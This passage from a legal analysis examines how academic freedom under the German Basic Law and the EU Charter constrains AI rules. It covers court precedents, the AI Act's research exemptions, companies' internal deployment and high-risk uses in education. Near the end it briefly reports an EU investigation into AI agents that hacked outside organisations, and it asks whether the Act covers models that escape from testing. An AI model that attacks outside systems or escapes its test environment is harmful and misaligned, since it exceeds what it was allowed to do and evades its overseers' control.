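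Professors therefore needed at least half of the votes on teaching, and more than half on research and appointments. Two dissenting judges thought the Court was doing the legislature's job, because the article doesn't mention votes. According to Susanne Baer, a judge of the Court from 2011 to 2023, these rulings rest on the principle that researchers themselves define what it means to use their freedom, so the state has to respect the logic of science and not steer it from outside.

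Article 5(3) has no limitation clause, but German courts still allow limits on research because they read the constitution as a single document whose provisions limit one another. Parliament may restrict research by statute if the restriction protects another constitutional interest, such as life, health, property or privacy. The Basic Law didn't expressly protect animals until 2002, when Parliament added them to Article 20a, which already obliged the state to protect natural resources. Before then, limits on animal experiments had an uncertain constitutional basis.

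An AI safety rule meant to protect patients or their data would easily pass this test. A rule meant to raise public confidence in AI products, or to help German companies compete, would probably fail it, even if it were sensible economic policy.

### What the EU court has decided

The Charter is less demanding on this point, because Article 52(1) accepts any objective of general interest that the EU recognises. The Court of Justice has explained Article 13 only once, in *Commission v Hungary* (2020), and that case did not involve a real safety aim.

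In 2017 Hungary changed its law so that universities from outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) could award degrees in Hungary only if their home governments had agreed to a treaty with the Hungarian government. Foreign universities also had to teach in their home countries. The main target was Central European University, an American-accredited institution in Budapest founded by the financier George Soros, a political opponent of the government. The European University Association's *EU court rules education amendments unlawful* reports that the law led the university to move most of its operations to Vienna.

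The Charter binds member states only when they implement EU law, and education is mostly a national matter. FRA's *European Commission v Hungary* (2020) reproduces the Court's reasons for applying the Charter anyway. Hungary had obligations towards foreign universities under a world trade agreement on services, and that agreement is part of EU law. The Court also held that a state implements EU law when it restricts the free movement of services or businesses and justifies the restriction by a public interest. If Hungary had reorganised only its own state universities, the Commission would have found it much harder to rely on Article 13.

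Where a Charter right matches one in the European Convention on Human Rights, the Charter must protect it at least as well. The Court therefore began with Strasbourg judgments such as *Mustafa Erdoğan v. Turkey* (2014), which protected a law professor whom judges had sued over an article criticising one of their rulings. It then went further, holding that Hungary's law limited academic freedom even though it didn't forbid anyone to say anything, because its conditions could deprive universities of the "autonomous organisational structure" needed for research and teaching.

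Kosta and Müller-Elmau (2026), in *Mapping Article 13*, find three elements in the judgment: a freedom for individual academics linked to expression, a guarantee of universities' organisation, and a state duty to protect universities against threats to their autonomy from any source. According to *Academic freedom in Europe*, an article comparing the two European courts, the Strasbourg court mainly protects what individual academics say, while the Court of Justice has emphasised the autonomy of institutions. Strasbourg's protection also has gaps. It did not cover Christopher Gillberg's refusal to share his research data.

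Hungary said its law was meant to protect public order and prevent bogus universities from deceiving students. The Court found no evidence of a serious threat. It also objected that the required treaty depended on the government's political will, so Hungary could keep a university out arbitrarily. The restrictions therefore didn't serve Hungary's stated aims, and the Court didn't need to decide whether a law that did serve them would have gone too far.

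The Court had another opportunity to apply Article 13 in *Boriss Cilevičs* (2022), a case about Latvia's rules on the language of university teaching. The Advocate General, who gives the Court an independent opinion, raised it, but the judges decided the case without it. Lawyers have to look to Germany for a court that weighed research against a serious risk.

### The Genetic Engineering Act

The closest precedent for an AI safety law concerns Germany's 1990 Genetic Engineering Act, which governs genetically modified organisms (GMOs), whose genes people have altered in ways that don't occur through natural breeding. Parliament added rules in 2004, partly to implement an EU directive, and amended them in 2008. One aim was to let modified, conventional and organic crops exist side by side.

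The state government of Saxony-Anhalt asked the Federal Constitutional Court to strike down parts of the Genetic Engineering Act, which a state may do without a concrete dispute. The court's press release, *Application for judicial review in the matter of the Genetic Engineering Act* (2010), lists the challenged provisions as two definitions, a public register of sites, the rules for handling modified products, and neighbours' claims for damage. The state argued, among other things, that the Act would deter universities from running field experiments. The court rejected the application in full on 24 November 2010 (Federal Constitutional Court, 2010).

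A farmer who wanted to grow an approved modified crop had to notify the federal office that kept the register at least three months before sowing. The notice contained the plant's name and identifier, its modified characteristics, the farmer's name and address, and the place and size of the field. A researcher releasing a plant in an authorised experiment had to give notice at least three working days beforehand. The office put the plant, its characteristics and the exact site online. It disclosed the farmer's name only to people who could show a justified interest, and only if the farmer had no stronger interest in secrecy. It deleted the data after 15 years.

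Saxony-Anhalt's best objection was that the register helped vandals find fields of modified crops, which activists had already been destroying. It suggested publishing only the municipality. The Court accepted that putting the sites online seriously interfered with privacy, because neighbours would know who farmed which field. But it held that informing the public about a disputed technology is a legitimate aim, even apart from any danger the information helps to prevent. It found that publishing only the municipality, or answering individual requests, would have been less effective in helping neighbouring farmers plan their sowing, and that protecting fields from criminals was a job for the police.

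The Court discussed research only briefly. It agreed that a duty to notify the office affects the conditions under which scientists carry out a project, and so restricts the scientific freedom protected by Article 5(3). But it found that the restriction "does not carry great weight" and that protecting health, property and the environment justified it.

The duties of care affected the work itself more directly. Anyone handling approved GMOs had to take precautions against substantial harm to other people's health, crops and property, and follow good professional practice, for example by keeping seeds apart and preventing pollen from reaching other fields. People who handled them commercially also needed the right knowledge, skills and equipment. The Court considered continuing care necessary even though the authorities had already assessed these plants before allowing them on the market,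 because an authorisation is a forecast and can't rule out unforeseen harm.

The court accepted that the duties restricted scientists' freedom to choose their questions and methods and to run their projects. It found this tolerable because the precautions had to be reasonable for the particular site and the Act didn't demand absolute safety, which would have amounted to banning plants that the law permitted.

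The liability rules, which did not exempt universities, were the harshest part for scientists. If pollen from a modified crop reached a neighbour's field, the neighbour could have a claim even if the grower had done everything right. He could claim, for instance, if he now had to label his harvest as genetically modified or could no longer sell it as organic. If several fields could have been the source, he didn't have to prove which one was. For experimental plants without market approval, a barely detectable trace could be enough for a claim.

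Here the Court weighed both sides in detail. It repeated its view that scholarship serves society best when "freed from considerations of utility for society and political expedience". Research on modified plants also produces the knowledge regulators need, and some experiments have to measure how the plant spreads. On the other side, scientists may not yet know how an experimental plant behaves or what it harms, and they may be unable to recall it once it has spread.

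The Court found it defensible for Parliament to use liability to make researchers think about risks early and choose their sites carefully. German law already made neighbours liable for many nuisances without fault, so an exemption would have favoured growers of genetically modified crops over everyone else. The seed industry had rejected a voluntary compensation fund, and a fund with state money would have passed the cost to taxpayers and weakened the incentive to be careful.

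### Reasoning from uncertainty

The Court held that because science hadn't settled the long-term effects of modified crops, the legislature had "a particular duty of care", partly towards future generations. This uncertainty gave parliament more room to act, so Saxony-Anhalt couldn't win by showing that nobody had proved the crops dangerous. Parliament's forecast stood unless the challenger could point to a milder rule that would obviously work as well.

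Taken alone, this would justify almost any restriction on a new technology, since the effects are always uncertain, but the facts of the case limit how far it applies. Pollen drifts onto land whose owners never agreed to the experiment, and some of the damage may be irreversible. Parliament had also accepted modified crops in principle and regulated how people grew them.

An AI model that runs on an isolated computer and that its makers can delete poses little risk to anyone outside the room. A model that advises nurses about real patients is closer to a field trial, because other people bear the risk of its mistakes. Lawyers who cite the 2010 judgment in support of AI rules will have to show that kind of risk to others, and saying that AI is unpredictable isn't enough.

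The judgment's reasoning on the duties of care also has a weakness. The Court first justified them as limits on the freedom to practise an occupation, which the Basic Law lets parliament regulate. It then said that the same reasons justified limiting research, which the Basic Law doesn't let parliament regulate in the same way. Those reasons did concern constitutional values, so the result may be right, but a court should assess separately how much a duty restricts science, and the Court did so only for liability. It also never tested the staff-competence rule against research freedom. An AI law that required a trained overseer in every laboratory would raise that question.

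### Outside control of teaching

Six years later the Federal Constitutional Court made clear that a good aim doesn't excuse a vague statute. North Rhine-Westphalia required universities to have their degree programmes accredited, which meant an outside agency had to approve their quality. The statute required the agencies to work "in accordance with applicable regulations" and left most of the content to other bodies. After an agency refused to accredit its programmes, a private college sued, and the administrative court in Arnsberg referred the statute to the Constitutional Court. The Court's press release, *Essential decisions concerning the accreditation of study programmes* (2016), summarises the outcome.

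In its order of 17 February, the Federal Constitutional Court (2016) held that freedom of teaching doesn't rule out requirements meant to ensure the quality of degree programmes. But the legislature must make the essential decisions itself, including what the agencies assess, how they proceed and how academics take part, and those decisions must respect the internal logic of research and teaching. The Court let the old rules continue until the end of 2017 at the latest, and the German states replaced them with a treaty. The Federal Constitutional Court (2020) restated the principle for universities generally when it dismissed a later complaint as inadmissible.

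This requirement constrains AI rules because legislators often leave the technical detail to others. Suppose a German state required universities to use only AI systems that "meet recognised safety standards", and a private committee wrote the standards. The state could require safety checks on teaching software, but the statute itself would have to specify at least what the checks are for, who carries them out and how academics are involved. The committee could decide the remaining details, such as how to measure an error rate.

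### Which court and which rights

A duty in an EU regulation applies to a German laboratory without any German statute, which changes both the court that reviews it and the text it is reviewed against. In 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court could review the genetic engineering rules against the Basic Law even though some of them implemented a directive. It didn't consult the Court of Justice because the rules were compatible with the Basic Law however the directive was interpreted.

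On 6 November 2019, the Federal Constitutional Court set out more clearly when it applies the Basic Law and when it applies the EU Charter, in two cases about old news reports. In one, a man convicted of murder decades earlier objected that a search for his name led to articles in the online archive of *Der Spiegel*, a news magazine. The judges applied the Basic Law because EU data-protection law lets each country make its own rules for journalism. In the other, a woman wanted Google to remove a link to a television report about how she had treated an employee. The judges applied the Charter because EU law governed search engines completely.

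| Where the duty comes from | Rights that protect a German laboratory | Court that can strike down the duty |
|---|---|---|
| An EU regulation that leaves no choice, such as the AI Act's duty to assign human oversight | The Charter, including Article 13 | Only the Court of Justice |
| A national rule made where EU law leaves a choice, such as whether inspectors need a judge's approval | Mainly the Basic Law, with the Charter in the background | The Federal Constitutional Court |
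| A purely national law, such as a state's accreditation rules | The Basic Law | The Federal Constitutional Court |

A German professor can therefore lose the advantage of Article 5(3) when a rule comes from the EU, because the Charter lets the EU justify restrictions with a broader set of aims, including a well-functioning common market. Since 1986, the Federal Constitutional Court has declined to review EU legislation under German constitutional rights as long as the EU generally offers comparable protection. It still reserves the power to act if the EU exceeds its powers or violates the core of the German constitution, but an order to keep logs is unlikely to do either.

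In practice, a professor or her university would wait for an authority to enforce the rule and then sue in an administrative court. If the judge doubted the EU regulation was valid, he would have to ask the Court of Justice, because national courts can't declare EU legislation invalid. Afterwards she could complain to the European Court of Human Rights. But that court presumes a state has respected the Convention if it only did what EU law required, unless the protection of rights was manifestly deficient.

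### Records and an overseer in one laboratory

The AI Act exempts much scientific work, so suppose the EU adopts a separate regulation without that exemption. Researchers at a university hospital have trained a model on 60,000 patient records to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They are testing it on two wards, where nurses see its warnings. The regulation requires them to document where the training data came from and which patients the data leave out. They must also keep logs for six months and appoint a trained person who can switch the system off.

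These duties limit research freedom, if only slightly. They affect how the team runs its project, as notifying the register did in 2010.

The rules protect patients from a faulty system and protect their medical data. Both aims would count as legitimate under the Basic Law and the Charter.

The rules are also suitable, because suitability requires only that they help to achieve their aim. If nine-tenths of the records came from men, doctors could learn from the documentation that the model might miss sepsis in women. If a patient deteriorated and nobody responded, the logs would help to show whether the model had failed or the nurse hadn't seen its warning. An overseer who can switch the system off wouldn't notice every fault, but she could limit the number of patients affected by the ones she did notice.

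The researchers' best arguments concern necessity. They might say that an ethics committee has already approved the study, but the committee sees the plan, and the danger may appear only on the ward. The 2010 judgment similarly found that authorising a plant couldn't replace care in the field. The researchers would do better to attack particular parts of the duty. A public register of their data sources wouldn't be necessary, because nobody has to plan around the study as neighbouring farmers do around a crop, and a file available to the regulator would protect patients equally well. Logs of experiments that never left the laboratory's computers wouldn't be necessary either. A careful court might uphold the regulation and read it as covering only the system in use on the wards.

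In the last step, the court compares the burden with the gain. Six researchers who each work 220 days a year for two years work 2,640 days in total. If documenting the final model takes ten days, the duty uses about 0.4% of their time, a small burden for information that could save a patient. If they had to write a separate file for each of 400 trial versions, at half a day each, they would lose 200 days, or almost 8%, mostly on models that no nurse ever saw. A court would almost certainly uphold the first duty but could well find the second excessive.

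The overseer needs separate treatment because she has power over other people's research. If the team or the hospital chooses her, and she can stop the warnings on the ward while the scientists keep studying the data, the burden is modest. If a ministry appoints her and she can halt the whole project, the rule takes a decision about research away from the researchers. That would conflict with the requirement in the 1973 judgment that professors have the decisive say on research. Under the Charter, the university could argue that the rule damages the autonomous organisation that the Court of Justice protected in the Hungarian case.

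The Court of Justice has never weighed a genuine safety rule against Article 13, and the German judgment doesn't bind it. But since a 1998 case on British beef exports, it has accepted that the EU may act against a health risk before the evidence is complete. The Court of Justice will therefore probably defer to lawmakers on uncertain risks at least as readily as the German court did.

### Approval of research topics

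If the regulation instead required researchers to get a ministry's approval of their topic before training any model, its aim could be just as good. The ministry might want to stop projects that could produce a tool for designing pathogens, and it could argue with some force that punishing anyone afterwards would be too late.

Approval would also help a little, since an official could refuse an openly dangerous proposal. But researchers often don't know at the start what a model will be able to do, and an application form that says "early detection of sepsis" would not reveal a problem that appears in month 14.

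The rule fails most clearly on necessity. The danger lies in particular acts, such as training on certain data or connecting a model to laboratory equipment, and a law can attach conditions to those acts. The Genetic Engineering Act, for example, required a permit to release an experimental plant into the open, but it didn't require scientists to get their research questions approved. A duty to notify risky experiments and run them on isolated computers would leave scientists free to choose their subjects, and it would probably catch more accidents than a form about topics.

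The balance changes too, because a refusal ends the sepsis team's entire project, whereas the documentation duty took them ten days. Scientists who expect a refusal will propose something safer for their careers, so the rule also affects projects that no official ever sees. A ministry could block a study of its own failures and call the decision a safety matter. Each project would depend on the government's political will, as a university's survival did in Hungary. A court might even hold that the rule violates the essence of academic freedom.

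Prior approval can be lawful, though. Germany's Stem Cell Act of 2002 requires a permit for every project that uses imported human embryonic stem cells, and reviewers must consider whether the research goals are important enough. The Act covers a small field, rests on concern for human embryos, and states the conditions for a permit. An AI licence might survive on similar terms if it covered dangerous experiments rather than whole topics. The legislature would have to list the few experiments covered and the grounds for refusal, give independent scientists a leading role in the decision, set a deadline and let applicants go to court. These terms would follow the accreditation ruling.

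EU legislation may soon directly address the approval of research topics. The Commission proposed a European Research Area Act on 2 December 2026, according to ABC Color's wire report *Bruselas propone blindar la libertad científica* (2026). According to Maassen and Palmowski (2026), in *The EU’s ERA Act will protect research freedom*, the proposal would guarantee researchers the freedom to formulate their own questions and develop their own methods. Public authorities couldn't require political or ideological approval of research questions, and universities couldn't use their autonomy to undermine their own academics' freedom. Researchers would have no right to funding for whatever they wanted to study.

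The ban on political approval would help the sepsis team only if they could show that the ministry's safety review was political in substance. The Act would have the same legal rank as any other EU regulation, so a later AI law could depart from it, and only the Charter would rank above both. In its *Resolution on the upcoming European Research Area (ERA) Act*, the European Parliament had asked for a separate law on research freedom with its own legal basis. The proposal now goes to Parliament and the member states' governments in the Council, which may change it, according to *ERA Act proposal* (2026) by EU-LIFE, an association of research institutes.

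Even so, the Act could matter a good deal outside Germany. Kosta and Müller-Elmau noted in a book published before the proposal that EU legislation on research freedom could make the whole Charter apply to disputes that are now purely domestic. A German professor facing a national approval law can already rely on Article 5(3), but a professor in a country with weaker protection would gain a European argument against her government without first having to find a trade agreement that it had broken.

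## The research exemption and the gaps around it

Most researchers in Europe will never need to invoke the Charter against the AI Act, because much of their work falls outside the Act's scope. Wernick and Meding (2025), in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, note that critics attacked the early drafts for lacking a research exemption, and that the Commission hadn't assessed the proposal's effect on academic work. Lawmakers then added two exemptions, which are worded similarly but protect different things. Neither fits very well with how people do AI research.

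### What the two provisions protect

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts an AI system or model, and whatever it produces, if its makers built it for scientific research and development alone and put it into service for nothing else. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development work on any AI system or model before it is placed on the market or put into service, but doesn't exempt testing in real-world conditions. The 2026 amendments left both paragraphs unchanged.

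*Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions* (Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis, 2026) calls Article 2(6) the scientific-use exemption and Article 2(8) the development-phase exemption. The first covers a particular system for as long as it serves only science, while the second covers a stage of the work, whatever the motive. A company building a tumour detector for sale is exempt until it launches the detector. A university that finishes a similar detector and runs it on archived scans for its own studies leaves the development phase on the first day of use and must then rely on Article 2(6).

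The exemption's scope depends largely on two definitions. "Putting into service" means supplying a system to a deployer for first use, or for one's own use in the Union, for its intended purpose, so systems that never leave the research group count too. "Placing on the market" means first supplying a system or a general-purpose model (one that can do a wide range of tasks, such as those behind chatbots) on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. Article 2(6) mentions only putting into service, which is a problem for researchers who post their work online.

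To be exempt under Article 2(6), a system must also be both built and used only for science. Under Recital 25, the Act still covers "any other AI system" that people may use for research. EU law has no common definition of "scientific research". Meszaros and colleagues think that whether an organisation is public or private may be a clue, but that the decisive question is whether the work serves science exclusively.

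When Article 2(6) does apply, it exempts a system from the whole Act, apparently including the outright bans in Article 5. Wernick and Meding disagree, warning that even in-house research on a banned practice could lead to liability because the bans cover use as well as sale. One of their examples is a published study that used facial recognition to infer people's political orientation. Their warning is hard to reconcile with Article 2(6), which makes the entire regulation inapplicable. A psychologist who builds such a system only to measure how well it works seems to be outside the Act, though data-protection law will still restrict what she does with the photographs.

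### Six cases

| Case | Is it exempt? | How firm is the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| A model that one laboratory built and uses only for its own studies | Yes, under Article 2(6) | Settled |
| A commercial chatbot that researchers use as a tool | No | Settled, except for research systems built on top of one |
| A hospital trial in which staff see the model's output | No | Settled, but silent trials are disputed |
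| A system built for practice that people later use only for research | No, on a literal reading | Disputed |
| A spin-off company that sells a laboratory's model | No, from the launch onwards | Settled for the company, disputed for the laboratory's earlier use |
| Model weights that researchers post on a public repository | Depends on whether posting places them on the market | Disputed |

The lawmakers evidently had the laboratory model in mind. The chatbot isn't exempt, because its maker built it for everybody. The University of Girona's *Artificial intelligence applied to university research and Investigation* likewise tells the university's researchers that the exemption doesn't cover tools already on the market. This usually makes little difference to them, because tasks like sorting transcripts are rarely high-risk.

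The rule is worse for people who study commercial systems. Suppose sociologists buy a hiring tool and feed it 10,000 invented CVs to see whether it marks down women. The vendor built it to rank real applicants, so it is a high-risk system. Read literally, Article 26 will require the sociologists, from December 2027, to assign human oversight, keep logs and follow the vendor's instructions for use, although nobody's job depends on the result. Those instructions are unlikely to provide for tests with invented CVs. A court could find a way around these duties, but the text doesn't provide one.

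The exemption may reach further when researchers build their own system around a commercial model. Article 2(6) covers "AI systems or AI models". Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, suggests that the "or" might exempt a system made solely for science even if the model inside it is a general product. He calls this an open question and notes that another commentary takes a different view. One word is weak support for his reading, but the reading makes sense for a laboratory whose software does nothing but send protein data to a commercial model, since the laboratory didn't make the model and the model's provider is still bound by the Act.

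In the hospital's sepsis trial, the nurses may act on the model's warnings. Article 2(8) doesn't cover the trial, because it tests the system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or other simulated environment. Article 2(6) doesn't cover it either, because the system is meant to help treat patients, so science isn't its sole purpose. The researchers can still run the trial with the patients' consent, the authorities' approval and a time limit.

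Meszaros and colleagues argue that a model may be undergoing real-world testing even if it runs silently, sending its predictions to the laboratory but not to the nurses, because the team is checking whether the system does the job it was designed for. If the team only checks the hardware or the data connection, the work probably stays in the development phase. This distinction is sensible but easy to blur, and they list ways a developer might exploit that. For example, a developer could declare one of a platform's three models for real-world testing while the other two, nominally still in the laboratory, learn from its data, or could train a model in Belgium and test it on patients in India. Meszaros and colleagues think such tricks are unlikely to work because the Act covers systems whose output affects people in the EU. That reason is weaker for the test in India, because the patients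 there aren't in the EU.

Meszaros and colleagues are less sure about a melanoma-detection system whose developers drop the idea of clinical use halfway through and finish it purely for research. They write that by definition the exemption shouldn't apply, but that this "would not be logical". One could also argue that the developers abandoned one system and developed another specifically for research. That reading would do little harm, since no patient depends on the result and the exemption would end if anyone later moved the system into clinical use. A hospital that buys a finished screening tool and uses it only for research can't make this argument.

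A spin-off company that sells the university's model must comply when it launches. Bizzaro and Napolitano (2025), in *Balancing Innovation and Regulation*, ask whether anyone would have to check the model back to its origin, which they consider impossible in practice. The rules for high-risk systems may require nearly that much, because the provider must document its data and design choices. If the sepsis team never noted the source of its 60,000 patient records, the company can't reconstruct it three years later.

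The university's position is less clear. The University of Girona treats applied research aimed at transfer or sale as subject to the Act, because its purpose isn't only scientific. That reading is too broad for the development phase, which Article 2(8) exempts whether or not the researchers hope to sell the result. But it may be right about a finished system that the laboratory uses every day while negotiating with investors. Many public funders require researchers to work with companies or pass on their findings, so universities will often be in this position even if they planned nothing commercial at the start.

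The Act takes full effect only in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), but many projects that begin today will still be running then.

### Posting a model online

AI researchers commonly publish code and trained models with their papers. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, encourages this so that others can check and reuse the work. Wernick and Meding argue that the practice can bring basic academic research under the Act, because uploading a model to GitHub or Hugging Face, websites where programmers share code and models, could count as placing it on the market. The Article 2(8) exemption ends when a model is placed on the market, and Article 2(6) exempts putting a system into service but doesn't mention placing it on the market, so a single upload could end both exemptions.

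A researcher's duties would depend on what she posts. The Act's high-risk duties apply to providers of systems. A web page where visitors can upload a scan and get a diagnosis is a system, but a file of weights, the numbers a model learns in training, is only a model. Wernick and Meding therefore advise researchers to publish models without such demonstrations. The advice is legally sound, though a demonstration is often the easiest way for a sceptical colleague to find out that a model doesn't work.

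General-purpose models have their own rules, which apply to the model itself. Bizzaro and Napolitano complain that researchers can't tell when adapting such a model makes them its provider. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines set a rough threshold, under which someone who modifies a model normally becomes a provider only if the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Academic groups that adapt a large open model for a study will rarely come near that, so this risk is smaller than it looks.

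One of three objections that Wernick and Meding consider to their view is that the Charter protects free science, so a court shouldn't assume that the Act regulates publication when it doesn't say so. They reply that lawmakers protected science through the exemptions they wrote, and that those don't cover everything scientists do. But EU courts read unclear legislation in line with the Charter, so its Article 13 could still lead a court to rule for the researcher.

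Another objection is that a free upload isn't a "commercial activity". Under the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to product rules, that depends on how regular the supply is, what is supplied and what the supplier intends. Non-profit bodies can act commercially, but occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists don't count. Wernick and Meding reply that the Act uses the term broadly enough to include professional work. Under the Blue Guide, though, a doctoral student who posts one model with one paper has a good case that the upload isn't commercial, while an institute that releases a new version every few months and supports the companies that use it has a much weaker one.

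The last objection is that the Act is product-safety law and research results aren't products. The reply that the Act also protects fundamental rights is convincing, because a model that misjudges asylum seekers does the same damage whether a company or a university posted it.

Researchers might also turn to Article 2(12), which exempts systems released under free and open-source licences. The exemption doesn't cover high-risk systems, banned practices or systems under the transparency duties of Article 50. Open general-purpose models get separate relief from some documentation duties, but not if they pose systemic risk, as *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) explains. To qualify, according to *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026), a study of Hugging Face, the publisher must allow unrestricted use and modification and describe the model's training and architecture. The study suggests that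 many publishers may wrongly think they are covered, and cites earlier work that found documentation for fewer than half of the models.

Wernick and Meding also suggest that researchers state that a model is for science only, restrict access accordingly, and make anyone who downloads it accept that using it for anything else may make them a provider. These terms support an argument under Article 2(6), but they forfeit the open-source exemption, which requires a licence that allows unrestricted use. An open licence is the better choice for a harmless model, while research-only terms are better for one that could easily end up in a high-risk use, though Wernick and Meding admit that nobody knows how far a disclaimer limits liability. The Hugging Face study found that most mentions of the AI Act were short statements that claimed compliance, classified the risk or passed responsibility to users,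 with little detail on how anyone had complied.

### When a company calls its own use research

The opposite complaint is that the exemption is too wide. A company could keep its strongest model in-house, use it to build the next one and call all of this research. Companies already use models before releasing them. According to Pistillo, OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before its release, and the evaluation group METR estimated in May 2026 that developers' internal models were about two months ahead of public ones.

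Pistillo thinks the Act probably covers a company's internal use of AI, but he calls the question open. His main argument is that the definition of "putting into service" includes supply for "own use in the Union". A company that gives its European engineers an unreleased AI agent has therefore put a system into service, even if no customer sees it. An American company that uses the agent only in California hasn't, unless people use its output in the EU.

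The case is harder for general-purpose models, because the Act applies to them only once somebody places them on the market. Pistillo relies on Recital 97, under which a provider that builds its own model into its own system, and puts that system into service, counts as having placed the model on the market. This would cover most serious internal use, because a company has to connect a model to tools and data before it can do much work. But under the same recital, the duties on models shouldn't apply to purely internal processes that aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. Pistillo mentions this exception in a footnote, but it would be the first argument a company's lawyers made. The dispute would then be about what counts as essential, and an agent that writes most of the code for a paid chatbot probably does.

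Even if the Act applies in principle, the company can still try to rely on Article 2(6), which exempts AI whose sole purpose is scientific research. That doesn't cover a general model that staff also use for legal work or recruitment, but a company could train a model only to do AI research and use it for nothing else. Pistillo then distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research, which Recital 25 exempts only until the product is in use. To separate the two, he borrows from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year and treats scaling up production as product development.

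On this analogy, training a small model to deceive in order to study deception is scientific, and so is building a model to find out how neural networks compute their answers. Work on getting more out of the company's chips is product-oriented. The analogy is useful for sorting work by purpose. Scale is a poor test because, as Pistillo points out, the Large Hadron Collider is enormous and still science, and models aren't measured in tonnes. Classifying work by purpose is still difficult, because a discovery about how models learn may be pure science at first and part of the training recipe a few months later.

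The company could also rely on Recital 159 of the GDPR, which defines scientific research broadly and includes technological development and privately funded work. Wernick and Meding cite commentators who accept that a unit like Google Health might sometimes qualify as scientific under the AI Act. If a court adopted the GDPR's meaning, the loophole would be real. But that would erase the distinction between product-oriented research and science in Recital 25 of the AI Act, so Pistillo's narrow reading is more likely to prevail.

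*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the EU is already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations, which raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents had happened, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed.

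Article 2(8) excludes real-world testing from the research exemption, but that exclusion was written for cases where somebody decided to test a system outside the laboratory. A company could say it had decided not to. It would still have to obey other EU law, including data-protection rules, because Article 2(8) itself requires this. And once a company has a general-purpose model with systemic risk on the market, its duty to assess and reduce that risk covers the model's whole life, including development before release. The gap therefore mainly concerns models that a company tests and never releases.

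### By activity, by institution or by size

The AI Act's exemptions depend on what people are doing. Lawmakers elsewhere have tried other criteria.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, which would take 10,000 chips nearly four months at 10^15 operations a second each. Its heaviest duties fall on those whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million. SB 53 has no general exemption for research, and it explicitly requires these large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, as Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) notes. They therefore can't argue that internal use falls outside the law, an argument Pistillo spends a chapter answering for the EU Act.

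New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, excluded accredited colleges and universities from its definition of large developers to the extent that they were engaged in academic research. That definition also relied on how much a developer had spent on computing. Governor Hochul signed the act that December in return for amendments that brought it closer to SB 53 and adopted its revenue threshold.

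The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, binds states and leaves them to regulate researchers. Like Article 2(8) of the AI Act, its Article 3(3) exempts research and development on systems that aren't yet available for use, but the exemption ends if testing has the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This handles the silent trial in the hospital better than the AI Act does, because the exemption depends on what the test could do to patients rather than where it takes place. The condition is vague, though. Almost any test on personal data could interfere with privacy, so a cautious state might leave researchers with very little exemption.

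| Exemption by | What it lets through | What it wrongly catches |
|---|---|---|
| Activity (AI Act, Council of Europe convention) | A company that can present product work as science | Researchers who audit commercial tools, and perhaps those who post models |
| Institution (RAISE Act, 2025 text) | A company's project that runs inside a university | Independent institutes and scholars without a university post |
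| Size (SB 53) | A small model with a dangerous speciality, such as designing pathogens | A rich university that trains a very large model purely to study it |

The university in the last row is a realistic example, because many American research universities take in more than $500 million a year. The computing threshold protects them for now, since hardly any could afford the training. As computing gets cheaper, the threshold will protect them less, and an exemption like New York's will matter more. The words "to the extent" in that exemption are well chosen, because a college that sells access to its model isn't doing academic research and shouldn't be exempt just because it is a college.

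Size is the best criterion for heavy duties on the most powerful models, because it doesn't depend on developers' stated motives and leaves almost all academic work alone. The AI Act already uses it in part, by presuming that models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose systemic risk. But size is useless for a hiring tool or a sepsis model, which can harm people however little computing it took to build. For these systems, the exemption should cover research as an activity and end when the system starts to affect people outside the study. An exemption by institution is the easiest to check, but it is the hardest to justify alone because an untested system is no safer for patients when it comes from a professor.

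The EU could fix the two main complaints separately. Stakeholders have asked for guidance on the research exemptions, particularly for pre-clinical research and medical products, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026). That guidance could say that posting a model with a paper isn't a commercial activity. Wernick and Meding would go further and have the EU confirm researchers' freedom to publish, with a label such as "pre-compliant research publications" to warn users and keep companies from using the same route. The rules on AI companies' internal use need an amendment, because if the Commission fined a company for a model it had never released, the case would depend on two conflicting sentences in a recital.

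## AI in admissions, grading and the classroom

The AI Act's research exemption does little for university teaching. In *Hochschulen im Kontext von Anbieter- und Betreiberpflichten*, a guide from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Spehn asks whether the exemption could extend to teaching. The question is natural in Germany, where one sentence of the Basic Law protects both research and teaching. But the exemption doesn't cover software that marks exams, because such software isn't made solely for scientific research.

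### Four high-risk uses and one ban

Annex III of the Act lists four educational uses as high-risk: deciding admissions or assigning people to programmes, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and monitoring tests for cheating. The list covers public and private institutions at every level, including adult education. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret the list. The Commission published the draft on 19 May and took comments until 23 June, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026).

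Admission includes deciding who gets a scholarship, because money can determine whether someone studies at all. A chatbot that answers general questions about entry requirements isn't covered. Placement systems are covered even though a teacher can override them, because a wrong recommendation can still hold a student back.

The European Commission distinguishes marking that counts towards a final result from feedback that only helps a student learn. It treats a program that proposes exam grades as high-risk, but not one that corrects pronunciation. *KI-Unterstützung und Rohpunkteschemata* (2025), an article on marking German law exams, describes two tools, DeepWrite and KlausurenKIste, that can each support both graded assessment and learning feedback. If a lecturer consults a tutoring program's reports when she decides final grades, the program becomes high-risk.

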